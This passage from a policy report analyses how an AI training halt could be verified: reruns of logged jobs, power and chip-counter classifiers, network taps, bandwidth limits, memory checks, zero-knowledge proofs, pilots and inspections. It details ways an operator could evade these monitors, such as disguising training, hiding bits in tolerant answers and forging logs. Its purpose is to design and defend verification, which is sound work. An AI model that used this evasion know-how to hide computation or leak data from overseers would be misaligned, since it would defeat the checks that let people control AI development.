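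Tolerance also lets a cheat hide information in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could encode about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among answers that would all pass. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but the gap is still serious for a check meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving.

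The alternative is to make a rerun give identical results. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. *Vosti* (2026) lists similar modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, and offers a way to prove in advance that the software will give the same answer however the chip groups its requests. *LLM-42* instead generates an answer quickly, replays it in a fixed format and releases only the tokens that the replay confirms. A verifier can then check whether two answers are the same. But identical results generally require the same type of chip and the same version of the software, so the rerun site would need to match the operator's.

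### Repeated work and idle chips

During training, a chip runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward to calculate how to adjust the weights. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Honest developers often discard some of these results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. The chip then performs more operations than the job requires, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit the difference.

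An operator could hide a lot of computing by falsely claiming to repeat every forward pass to save memory. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass, so repeating every forward pass increases the work from three units to four. The false claim could therefore free a quarter of the chips' time, which at the 10,000-chip site would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in under five days. This would not be easy, because the chips would have to keep the results they claimed to discard, leaving less memory for a second model. Limiting the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for an inference-only rule, would avoid the problem because the limit works even if the logs are inaccurate.

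*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) counts another gap as an open problem. A developer could do forbidden computing elsewhere and feed the results into a checked job disguised as training data. A rerun of the job would still match perfectly. Closing this gap would mean tracing where the data came from as well as what the chips did with it.

Idle chips are a simpler problem but still a big one. Commercial services keep spare chips for busy periods. If the chips at the 10,000-chip site were idle a fifth of the time, the operator could use that time to complete a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in under six days. A verifier could require the operator to switch off spare chips, but restarting them when customers needed them would take time.

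The verifier could instead keep the chips occupied with a memory challenge, filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If all the data is still there, the memory had no room for a model. The machine has to reply faster than it could fetch the data from elsewhere. Fetching takes a microsecond or two, while reading from its own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nobody has yet shown that a verifier can measure this difference reliably over a data centre's network. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 machines would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow to write to. Without the disks it would take about 43 minutes. That is too slow for chips that switch between customers all day, though probably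 acceptable for reserve chips that sit unused for weeks.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also considers proof of work, a calculation that takes a known amount of effort to do and very little to check. If proofs of work or memory covered more than 95 per cent of a site's computing, developers would have less than 5 per cent for secretly generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The essay estimates that such strict measures could probably achieve at least a year's delay if governments introduced them early enough. Proof of work on idle chips would waste electricity, but this is a modest drawback compared with a halt that can't be verified.

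### Where to rerun a rival's secrets

Rerunning the sampled jobs could expose the model weights, training methods and customers' messages in the entries. Shavit therefore proposed doing it on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that this kind of rerunning was one to five years away.

Building machines that both sides trust may be the hardest part. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip so well that it would probably not show up even under an electron microscope.

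The draft therefore proposes a rerun site that does not need a chip both sides trust. It would sit inside the operator's data centre and contain at least three small sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set would receive the same entries and rerun the same jobs, and no answer would leave the site unless the sets' results matched. Both sides would see everything that left, normally only the hashes of the entries that passed or failed. The site could be as small as three racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than an entire data centre.

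Exact reruns need the same type of chip the operator used, which the verifier may have good reason to distrust. The draft proposes using such a chip for the heavy calculation but giving it only the inputs, not the result the operator claimed, so that a rigged chip can't fake a match. A much simpler device, which the verifier does trust, then compares the two results.

It might also be possible to get the same results from different chips. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) did so in *Verde* on several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations. Their method sends a job to several machines and guarantees the correct result if at least one is honest. If the results differ, the method finds the first step where they diverge, and a referee redoes only that step. This suits two rivals because each can trust its own machine. The verifier's machine could still leak what it processes,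 so the sealed room is still necessary.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it, would remove the need for a shared site. But Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical, citing a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. That is right if the operator has to prove every token, but proving only a sample takes much less computing. At that speed, 100 machines could prove about 3,200 tokens a day, the size of the sample in Cankaya and colleagues' example. The largest models are more than a hundred times bigger than the 7-billion-weight model, so this method does not yet work for them. Specialists at FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reported that researchers had narrowed the gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models were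 increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### One detection is enough

All of these designs would fail if they had to make cheating impossible. Shavit assumes that the verifier faces a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that would break the rules only if it could still appear compliant. This helps the verifier, because a government that wants its rival to keep the halt has to avoid detection on every false entry, while an openly hostile attacker can fail repeatedly and try again.

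A secret run is also more likely to be caught the longer it lasts. Suppose a cheat hides one in 5 per cent of the log entries at the 10,000-chip site, and the verifier reruns only ten entries a month. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes nearly eight months, during which the verifier checks about 77 entries and has a 98 per cent chance of finding a false one. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 23 days, during which the verifier checks about eight entries and has a 34 per cent chance. In the earlier bet on cheating, a 34 per cent chance is too low to deter a state with as much to gain as to lose, but rerunning 100 entries a month would raise it to 98 per cent.

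A government could, however, build a copy of the rerun site, practise on it in secret and try to cheat only when its forgeries passed every time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore recommends several different kinds of check, all of which a cheat would have to defeat at every attempt.

Reruns also produce false alarms. If one honest entry in 10,000 fails its rerun because of a hardware fault, a verifier who reruns 3,200 entries a month has a 27 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that month at an innocent site. Requiring two mismatches before raising an alarm would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 4 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of catching a log that is 0.1 per cent false from 96 per cent to 83 per cent. A better response to a mismatch would be to rerun many more entries from the same chips and hours, because a stray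 fault is unlikely to recur, while a forged stretch of work would probably fail again.

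## Instruments that record what chips do

To find a job that an operator left out of its log, a verifier needs evidence from the chips or from the cables that power and connect them.

### Power draw and chip counters

Training runs the same kind of forward pass as inference, then adds a backward pass and a weight update. The update is the easiest step to recognise because during it the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and its power draw dips briefly. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause at the same time to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls about once a second.

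Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. They built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Reading the counters does not slow the chips. The counters show how busy each chip is but nothing about the weights or the data.

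Even with that accuracy, the classifier would raise many false alarms across a whole site. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the 30-second periods in which a chip was doing permitted work. If 10,000 chips were serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment.

Accuracy also falls when the operator tries to deceive the classifier. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, they designed disguises with access to the classifier's inner workings, and some escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on but only 43 to 87 per cent of the runs that used a new one. The results for new disguises matter more for a halt, because a cheating government will not supply examples of its methods.

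The operator owns the counters, and software it controls can report false readings. The readings can therefore be trusted only if the chips protect and sign them and the operator cannot replace the monitoring software. No hardware can yet guarantee this against tampering by a government.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four disguises. Their classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It detected the fourth, which mixed light training into ordinary inference, only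 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind.

Disguising the training cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days. That would give a verifier more time, although a government with plenty of chips might accept the delay.

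The operator would worry about what else a probe could pick up, since researchers have used such signals to reconstruct a model's design and even its weights. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their accuracy hardly changed when they cut the rate 256-fold. An operator could reasonably insist on slower sampling, which should reveal less.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 during permitted work only and flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate that would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. A verifier would have to ignore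 isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once.

The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, which everyone notices. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. In one test, when training made up about 5 per cent of part of the reference, the monitor completely missed training disguised in one of the ways tested. The tests also used a small model, with 168 million weights, and an operator who did not adapt the disguises to the monitor.

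### One meter for the whole site

Metering a site's main power supply would take less work than clamping a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. Two readings a second for five minutes were enough for their method to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of periods with no large training run.

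Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested worked well, and its strongest version hid the training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms at about one innocent site in a thousand. But 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably have escaped detection however long the verifier watched. In a small experiment, the disguise raised the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 per cent, so a 29-day run would take about 56 days.

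These results come from a model of a data centre, because companies keep measurements of real ones private. The method could also give false alarms, because it detects a rhythm that other work can produce. A company evaluating an AI model on a huge batch of questions overnight might trigger one, as might some servers that only read customers' prompts. A heat sensor would be even less useful for this purpose, because the cooling system smooths out changes that last only a second.

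A verifier might hope to ignore the type of work and use total energy to cap the amount of computing. The cap turns out to be loose, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy that an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, all of which the operator chooses. An operator can do the declared work efficiently and spend the energy saved on something else:

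largest hidden work = (most energy the declared work could plausibly use − energy it really used) ÷ energy per hidden operation

With a power meter alone, the worst case was hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because chips work faster in less precise number formats. Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. When the verifier could rerun the declared work and observe the chips' settings, the worst case fell to 5.9 per cent. At the 10,000-chip site used in earlier examples, a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take under three days at 41 per cent and about 20 days at 5.9 per cent. Power readings are therefore much more useful alongside reruns than in place of them.

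All the classifiers depend on training looking different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this difference may shrink as developers fine-tune more and do more of their computing during inference.

### Following one request through a network tap

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. It can make a complete record of what enters and leaves a group of chips, though not of what each chip is doing, and the operator must later explain that record.

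How much a tap records depends on where it is placed. Chips exchange data with their own memory and with neighbouring chips at terabytes a second, and Baker and colleagues think tapping those links would be very difficult. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and use more standard parts. But Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks misses data passing between chips in the same rack. Links to the outside world are the easiest to tap because they mostly carry requests, answers and files.

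The August 2026 reference architecture, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, starts with those outer links. When a customer asks a model to summarise a contract, the request travels down an optical fibre to a group of servers. A splitter, little more than two strands of glass fused together, sends a copy of the light to the verifier's tap. Simple circuitry in the tap processes the stream without interpreting it, so the contract is mixed in with file transfers and other customers' messages.

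The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, the short fingerprint described in the last section, and sends out only the hashes. A second splitter gives the operator the same output. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends nothing else. A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing or colour of its light signal, so the operator's equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them on a new signal. The verifier also gets a copy of that signal and can check that the operator did not change the hashes. The operator stores the original traffic and keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job.

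Later, the verifier picks a random set of hashes that happens to include the contract's. The selection goes to the sealed rerun site through a link that carries light in only one direction. The operator supplies the matching traffic, and the machines inside check it against the hashes, reassemble the request and rerun the job as described earlier. They also check that the job was permitted, which under an inference-only rule means it used an approved model and did not change the weights.

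The verifier never sees the contract. Only a short result leaves the site, normally the hashes that passed or failed, and nothing leaves if the machines disagree. A machine could be rigged to leak information one bit at a time through deliberate disagreements, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

Much of this equipment resembles commercial products. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy its network traffic and record its timing. The target cost for the reference architecture is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the $3 billion cluster of 100,000 H100s mentioned earlier, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Nobody has built the full system at any size. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a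 demonstration tap in a few months from fairly cheap parts.

Taps on the outer links are meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving, not to stop the run itself. An operator might try to use the new model inside the building, but its answers would still have to pass a tap to reach anyone outside, and a rerun on an approved model would not reproduce them. Cankaya and colleagues also want the device to rewrite the parts of each network message where an operator could hide data, using random numbers that both sides help generate.

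The operator might bypass the cables, for example by sending signals over radio or the power lines. The architecture is meant to keep these signals below a few kilobits a second, not to block them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The sealed site needs far stricter protection, because the verifier's machines handle the operator's secrets there and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out of either place.

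Some problems remain unsolved. Data centres carry a lot of traffic that belongs to no particular job, and an operator would have to be able to explain nearly all of it. Training that spans several buildings would require monitoring the links between them, at much higher speeds. The architecture's designer suggests recording a random selection of these fibres, without the operator ever knowing which. Readers of the draft also objected that AI programs judging whether a customer's use was forbidden would produce many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among them. This objection is weaker for a halt, which needs a list of approved models but no judgement about what customers ask.

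### Limiting the traffic between chips

A simpler option, already mentioned for an inference-only rule, is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, so that they can easily send out text but not training updates.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that common chat services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. If each of the 72 chips in an Nvidia GB200 rack produced 2,000 tokens a second, the rack would send out about 29 megabytes (230 megabits) a second with that formatting. At that rate, sending one full update of a model with a trillion weights (about a terabyte) would take nearly 10 hours, while an ordinary cluster exchanges an update about once a second. If the operator sent bare text at about 4 bytes a token, the limit could be 50 times lower and one update would take about 20 days.

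*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Amodo has built a prototype that limits the traffic of a single tray of chips, using a type of network processor that data centres already buy.

A limit on traffic reveals almost nothing about the operator's work, and the verifier does not need to recognise training or rerun anything. But the verifier must be sure that every cable goes through a limiter and that nobody adds another after the inspection. The margin is also smaller than the example suggests, because techniques for training across distant sites greatly reduce the traffic. Reinforcement learning may need less communication than pre-training, so a limit that stops pre-training might not stop reinforcement learning.

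The limiters would also inconvenience honest operators. A group of chips behind a tight limit can serve only models that fit inside the group, and loading a new model takes much longer. At 230 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model onto the group would take 10 hours, the same as the training update. A treaty could allow faster traffic inward than outward, but then only the outward limit would slow the exchange of training updates between groups.

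### Memory checks

Memory checks test what a machine is holding at a particular moment. As the last section described, a verifier can fill a machine's memory with random data to leave no room for a hidden model. Baker and colleagues suggest a variant for machines in use, in which the tap requests pieces of an approved model's weights. If those weights fill most of the memory, little room is left for anything else.

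Both versions rely on the speed of the reply. Even the fastest data centre disks take about 3 microseconds to respond, some 30 times as long as ordinary memory, so a verifier should be able to rule out that the reply came from a disk. It is unproven whether a verifier can also rule out the memory of a neighbouring machine. The timing device would probably have to sit close to the server, so a large site would need a great many of them.

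The checks reveal very little to the verifier, which either chose the data it asks for or already has a fingerprint of it. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, proposed using the checks as the basis for proving what a data centre is doing, which could reduce the need to replace or modify its hardware.

### Secure enclaves and add-on processors

Secure enclaves are protected areas inside a chip, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs there. Many modern processors and some AI chips, including the H100, have them. The chip can sign a statement about which software and which model it has loaded. This signed statement is the most convenient evidence available, since it needs no new equipment and cloud customers already use enclaves to protect their data.

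Attestation from a chip's secure enclave is poor evidence between rivals, because both sides must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Enclaves also offer limited protection against someone who can take the chip apart, and current versions do not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The workshop's participants thought that evidence generated inside an adversary's own data centre was unlikely to be enough by itself.

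Tamper-evident add-on processors are meant to fix the trust problem. The small secure processor described earlier, which would share a protective casing with each AI chip and report its location, could also record the chip's work, sign the record and perhaps block forbidden jobs. In one family of designs, called FlexHEG, it could account for all the chip's computing, which would support a claim that the chip did not perform certain operations. These designs are still at an early stage.

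They also add another chip that both sides have to trust, unlike the tap and the sealed site. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way of checking a chip for hidden changes gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Engineers cannot repair such changes after installing the chip.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs may be closer to practical use than the earlier estimate of about 2,646 seconds a token suggests. The reference architecture cites a faster system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one A100 could produce about 108 such proofs a day.

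This may already be practical for some models, because a verifier needs proofs for only a random sample of requests. In the architecture's example, a company runs 200,000 chips and sets aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof is valid, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the company's declared requests broke the rules. By the same estimate, a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips, or half a per cent of the fleet, to produce the same number of proofs.

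That estimate for larger models is an extrapolation. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding errors. Systems like zkLLM keep the weights secret but reveal the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has, which companies may not want a rival to know. The proofs also cover only declared requests, so the taps or some other instrument would still have to show that the list of requests was complete. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and elsewhere are trying to extend the method to prove how much computing a training run used.

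### Comparing the instruments

The ratings in the last column assume that the operator is a government with physical control of its own chips.

| Instrument | Readiness in December 2026 | Access needed | What it could leak | Resistance to a state adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Already in chips; classifiers tested | Software on every server | How busy each chip is | Poor, because the owner can forge readings |
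| Current probe on each chip | Tested on single chips | Inside every server | Possibly model designs, if the probe is fast | Fair, if guards protect the probes |
| Site power meter | Meters exist; detection tested in simulation | Main power supply | Times of heavy activity | Fair, but other work can imitate training |
| Network taps | Parts available; a pilot under way | Every link out of the monitored group | Only hashes, if the design works | Potentially strong, with reruns and guards |
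| Bandwidth limits | Experiments and a prototype | Every link between groups | Almost nothing | Good against pre-training, if nobody adds cables |
| Memory checks | Early experiments | Close to every server | Almost nothing | Unproven |
| Secure enclaves | Already in many chips | The chip maker's keys | Which software and model ran | Poor against physical attack |
| Add-on secure processors | Early designs | Every chip or server | Depends on the design | Uncertain, since both sides must trust them |
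| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on medium-sized models | The operator's cooperation | The model's architecture | Strong, but only for declared work |

Most of these instruments would work with the chips that data centres already have. Power meters, taps, bandwidth limiters and memory checks stay outside the chip, and a probe clamps around its power cable. Zero-knowledge proofs are software. But owners cannot add an enclave to a chip that lacks one. Technicians could put an add-on processor in a casing around an existing chip, but they would have to handle every chip. Building the processor into new chips would mean waiting for the next generation.

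Meters and bandwidth limiters are probably the quickest to install, since a site has far fewer power feeds and outer cables than chips. A limiter can prevent some violations, while a meter only gives a reason to investigate one. Neither can show that an approved model is running, because that requires taps and reruns. If all of these were combined, a cheat would have to deceive the power meter, keep its traffic under the limit and produce a false log that passes the reruns. But the combination is only as reliable as its installation, and a government that built the data centre knows the building better than any inspector.

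### The pilots of 2026

On 17 May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the AViD Workshop, which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted alongside a computer security conference. They thought that proving which model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because companies want to know whether an insider has tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for rerunning computations that works even when results do not repeat exactly. Many of the other approaches were not ready for large-scale use, and proving facts about training is left to future research.

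Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It uses the statistical test from the last section, which checks an operator's answers against the verifier's own copy of the model. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and hashing of network traffic. Its announcement gives no detection rates, costs or slowdowns, so the pilot is so far evidence that engineers think the parts can work together, but not of how well they perform.

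The startup Lucid Computing has set up a test with an independent opponent. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The system must support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. An added controller checks each server's basic software before startup and signs the server's power readings. Network equipment restricts and measures traffic, enclaves report which model is loaded, and another machine compares all this with the operator's signed list of jobs.

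The institute's red team (people hired to break the system) writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The team will try to forge readings, tamper with the hardware and smuggle data past the network equipment. Both sides agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is planned to last 18 months, and its announcement gives targets but no results. One target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. At a 10,000-chip site, 10 per cent of the computing could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days if it went undetected. Meeting the target would therefore help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP but not one as low as MIRI's.

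Lucid Computing says that its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest part may be confirming that so many devices are installed correctly. A progress review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, finds that algorithms have advanced a great deal across the field, but that physical security, the installation of taps and the protection of the rerun machines are behind schedule. At the time of the review, nobody had begun trying to break a complete rerun system.

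## On-site inspections and rulings on disputed evidence

The instruments described in the last section work only if they were installed properly and have not been tampered with. Inspectors have to enter the building to check this and to find out what caused an alarm.

### What a visit can establish

Inspectors at a data centre would probably start by picking racks at random, comparing the chips' serial numbers with the register, and checking the seals on the power meters and network taps. They would also follow cables by hand, looking for any that bypass the traffic limiters. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit plants during construction to make sure the finished building has no hidden rooms.

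Inspectors can also read records kept for other purposes, such as delivery notes, repair tickets and accounts. One log is fairly easy to forge, but forging every document that should agree with it is much harder because the people who handle those documents might notice.

Interviews are less dependable. Suppose 50 of a company's 500 technical staff know about a banned run, inspectors interview 30 people at random, and each insider has a one in ten chance of revealing something. The chance that at least one interviewee does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. A state could lower that chance by telling only a small, carefully vetted group. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to know about a run as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

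The MIRI treaty would allow officials from a researcher's own government to oversee interviews with that researcher and prevent misconduct. Few people would report their government with an official in the room. Baker and colleagues suggest regular contact between inspectors and staff, which seems better, especially if everyone has to attend, because then meeting an inspector would not mark anyone as an informer.

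*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Existing inspectorates have handled this limitation in different ways.

### Three working inspectorates

Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's factories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, report that 30 Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors on both sides could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but according to Scher and colleagues they could not enter the trucks or the factories.

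Scher and Thiergart think that states could monitor data centre gates in this way, and put inspectors' cameras inside, within two years. Guards would be good at stopping people from moving racks of chips out, but much worse at stopping them from taking a finished model, which they could send over a cable or carry out on a small drive.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers too many sites to station inspectors at each one. In 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, or about two per site. Between visits the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. Two visits a year would be far too few for a data centre that could complete a banned run in a month. The largest data centres would need resident inspectors, as at commercial nuclear power plants in the United States, where the regulator places two at each plant.

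The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection when it judges its information insufficient (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). It asked North Korea for one in 1993, and North Korea refused.

A dispute with Iran shows how slowly a ruling can come even when inspectors find physical evidence. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites that it visited in 2019 and 2020, and spent years asking Iran to explain them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the agency's board declared Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. Evidence in a data centre can disappear sooner, because a chip keeps no trace of a training run once someone clears its memory, whereas uranium particles stay in the soil.

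War then interrupted the inspections. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that all declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use. The IAEA (2026) stopped all its fieldwork in Iran the next month, and by June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. A halt on training would need a rule for interrupted inspections, since a state could complete a run within weeks of the inspectors' departure. The MIRI treaty requires operators to switch chips off when the verifier can't establish what they are doing, but a government that had expelled the inspectors might ignore that requirement too.

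The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 100 inspectors. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors on a routine visit receive a briefing of up to three hours, then have a right to unimpeded access to the plant site, where they can question people and inspect records. They also have diplomatic immunity.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls this the treaty's most significant feature, but no member has ever used it. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued for one in Syria after a gas attack killed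 about 43 people in the town of Douma in April 2018, but no member requested it. OPCW investigators, working under a different procedure, blamed the Syrian air force for the attack in January 2023.

A state that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish or malicious, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have not invoked challenge inspections against suspects protected by a great power. Under a training halt, the main suspects would be great powers themselves.

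### The pattern across 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied which kinds of inspection states choose, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

- Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time.
- Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for treaties between two.
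- Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.
- All ten clauses against interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven bans on concealment, appeared in treaties between two states.

These percentages come from small numbers. They are consistent with institutional inspectors in 3 of 61 two-state mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. Several of the two-state treaties are also between the same two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union. The data cover what governments agreed to, so they can't show which kind of inspector catches more cheating.

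Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, which would rely first on continuous remote monitoring and use on-site visits as a backstop. This seems right for a treaty with many members. But a halt would begin with the United States and China, and their data also suggest that two rivals usually prefer to send their own inspectors. A halt would probably need both a treaty inspectorate and national inspectors, as the MIRI treaty proposes.

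### Inspectors inside the AI companies

In the AI Frontiers essay mentioned earlier, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety proposed "whole-lab inspection", which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. The inspectors could read the companies' records, question employees and examine equipment, but could not operate anything. Companies could arrange this quickly because they already log their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records for signs of a breach.

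Human inspectors can check rules that no sensor can, such as a ban on AI systems doing research unsupervised. Choussat and Khoja think this alone could support many years of slower development while engineers built better instruments. But the records would come from the company's own systems, and a government determined to cheat could order the company to falsify them. Inspectors also should not trust the company's own AI to do the searching. Most importantly, they would see only the companies they knew about. Choussat and Khoja would look for secret projects using chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, so their plan depends on an accurate chip count as much as any other plan does.

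The US government's first objection to on-site inspections would be that China would use them to steal from AI companies. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that many leading AI developers are relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated spying. In testimony to a House committee the same month, Mahmood accused China of an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to take American AI technology. Committees that hear this evidence are unlikely to support letting Chinese officials read the companies' code.

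Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets leak anyway, because staff change jobs and publish their work, and spies can bribe employees or break into networks. This is partly true, but a spy who steals fragments learns less than an inspector with access to everything. Mahmood puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If China already had every American secret, chips and other resources would have to account for the whole gap. Stolen methods would be less useful during a halt, but a secret project could use them at once, and anyone who had them could use them after the halt ended.

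Scher and colleagues would let military and intelligence sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign visitors less access. They admit that other treaty members might think this unfair. A state planning to cheat would naturally choose such a site, though the danger depends on how many chips it holds. Lighter checks on a thousand H100s would be tolerable under a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not under one of 10^24, which those chips could reach in a month. A treaty could therefore cap the number of chips at lightly inspected sites, with a lower cap for a lower training limit.

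According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their employment to seven years.

Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of the 60 largest data centres would take about 600 people, since each post needs five to cover every shift. That is six times the OPCW's inspectorate. Paying each inspector $500,000 a year would cost $300 million annually, a tenth of the price of a single cluster of 100,000 H100s. But international organisations rarely pay such salaries, and an inspector who hopes to work for an AI company next might hesitate to accuse it.

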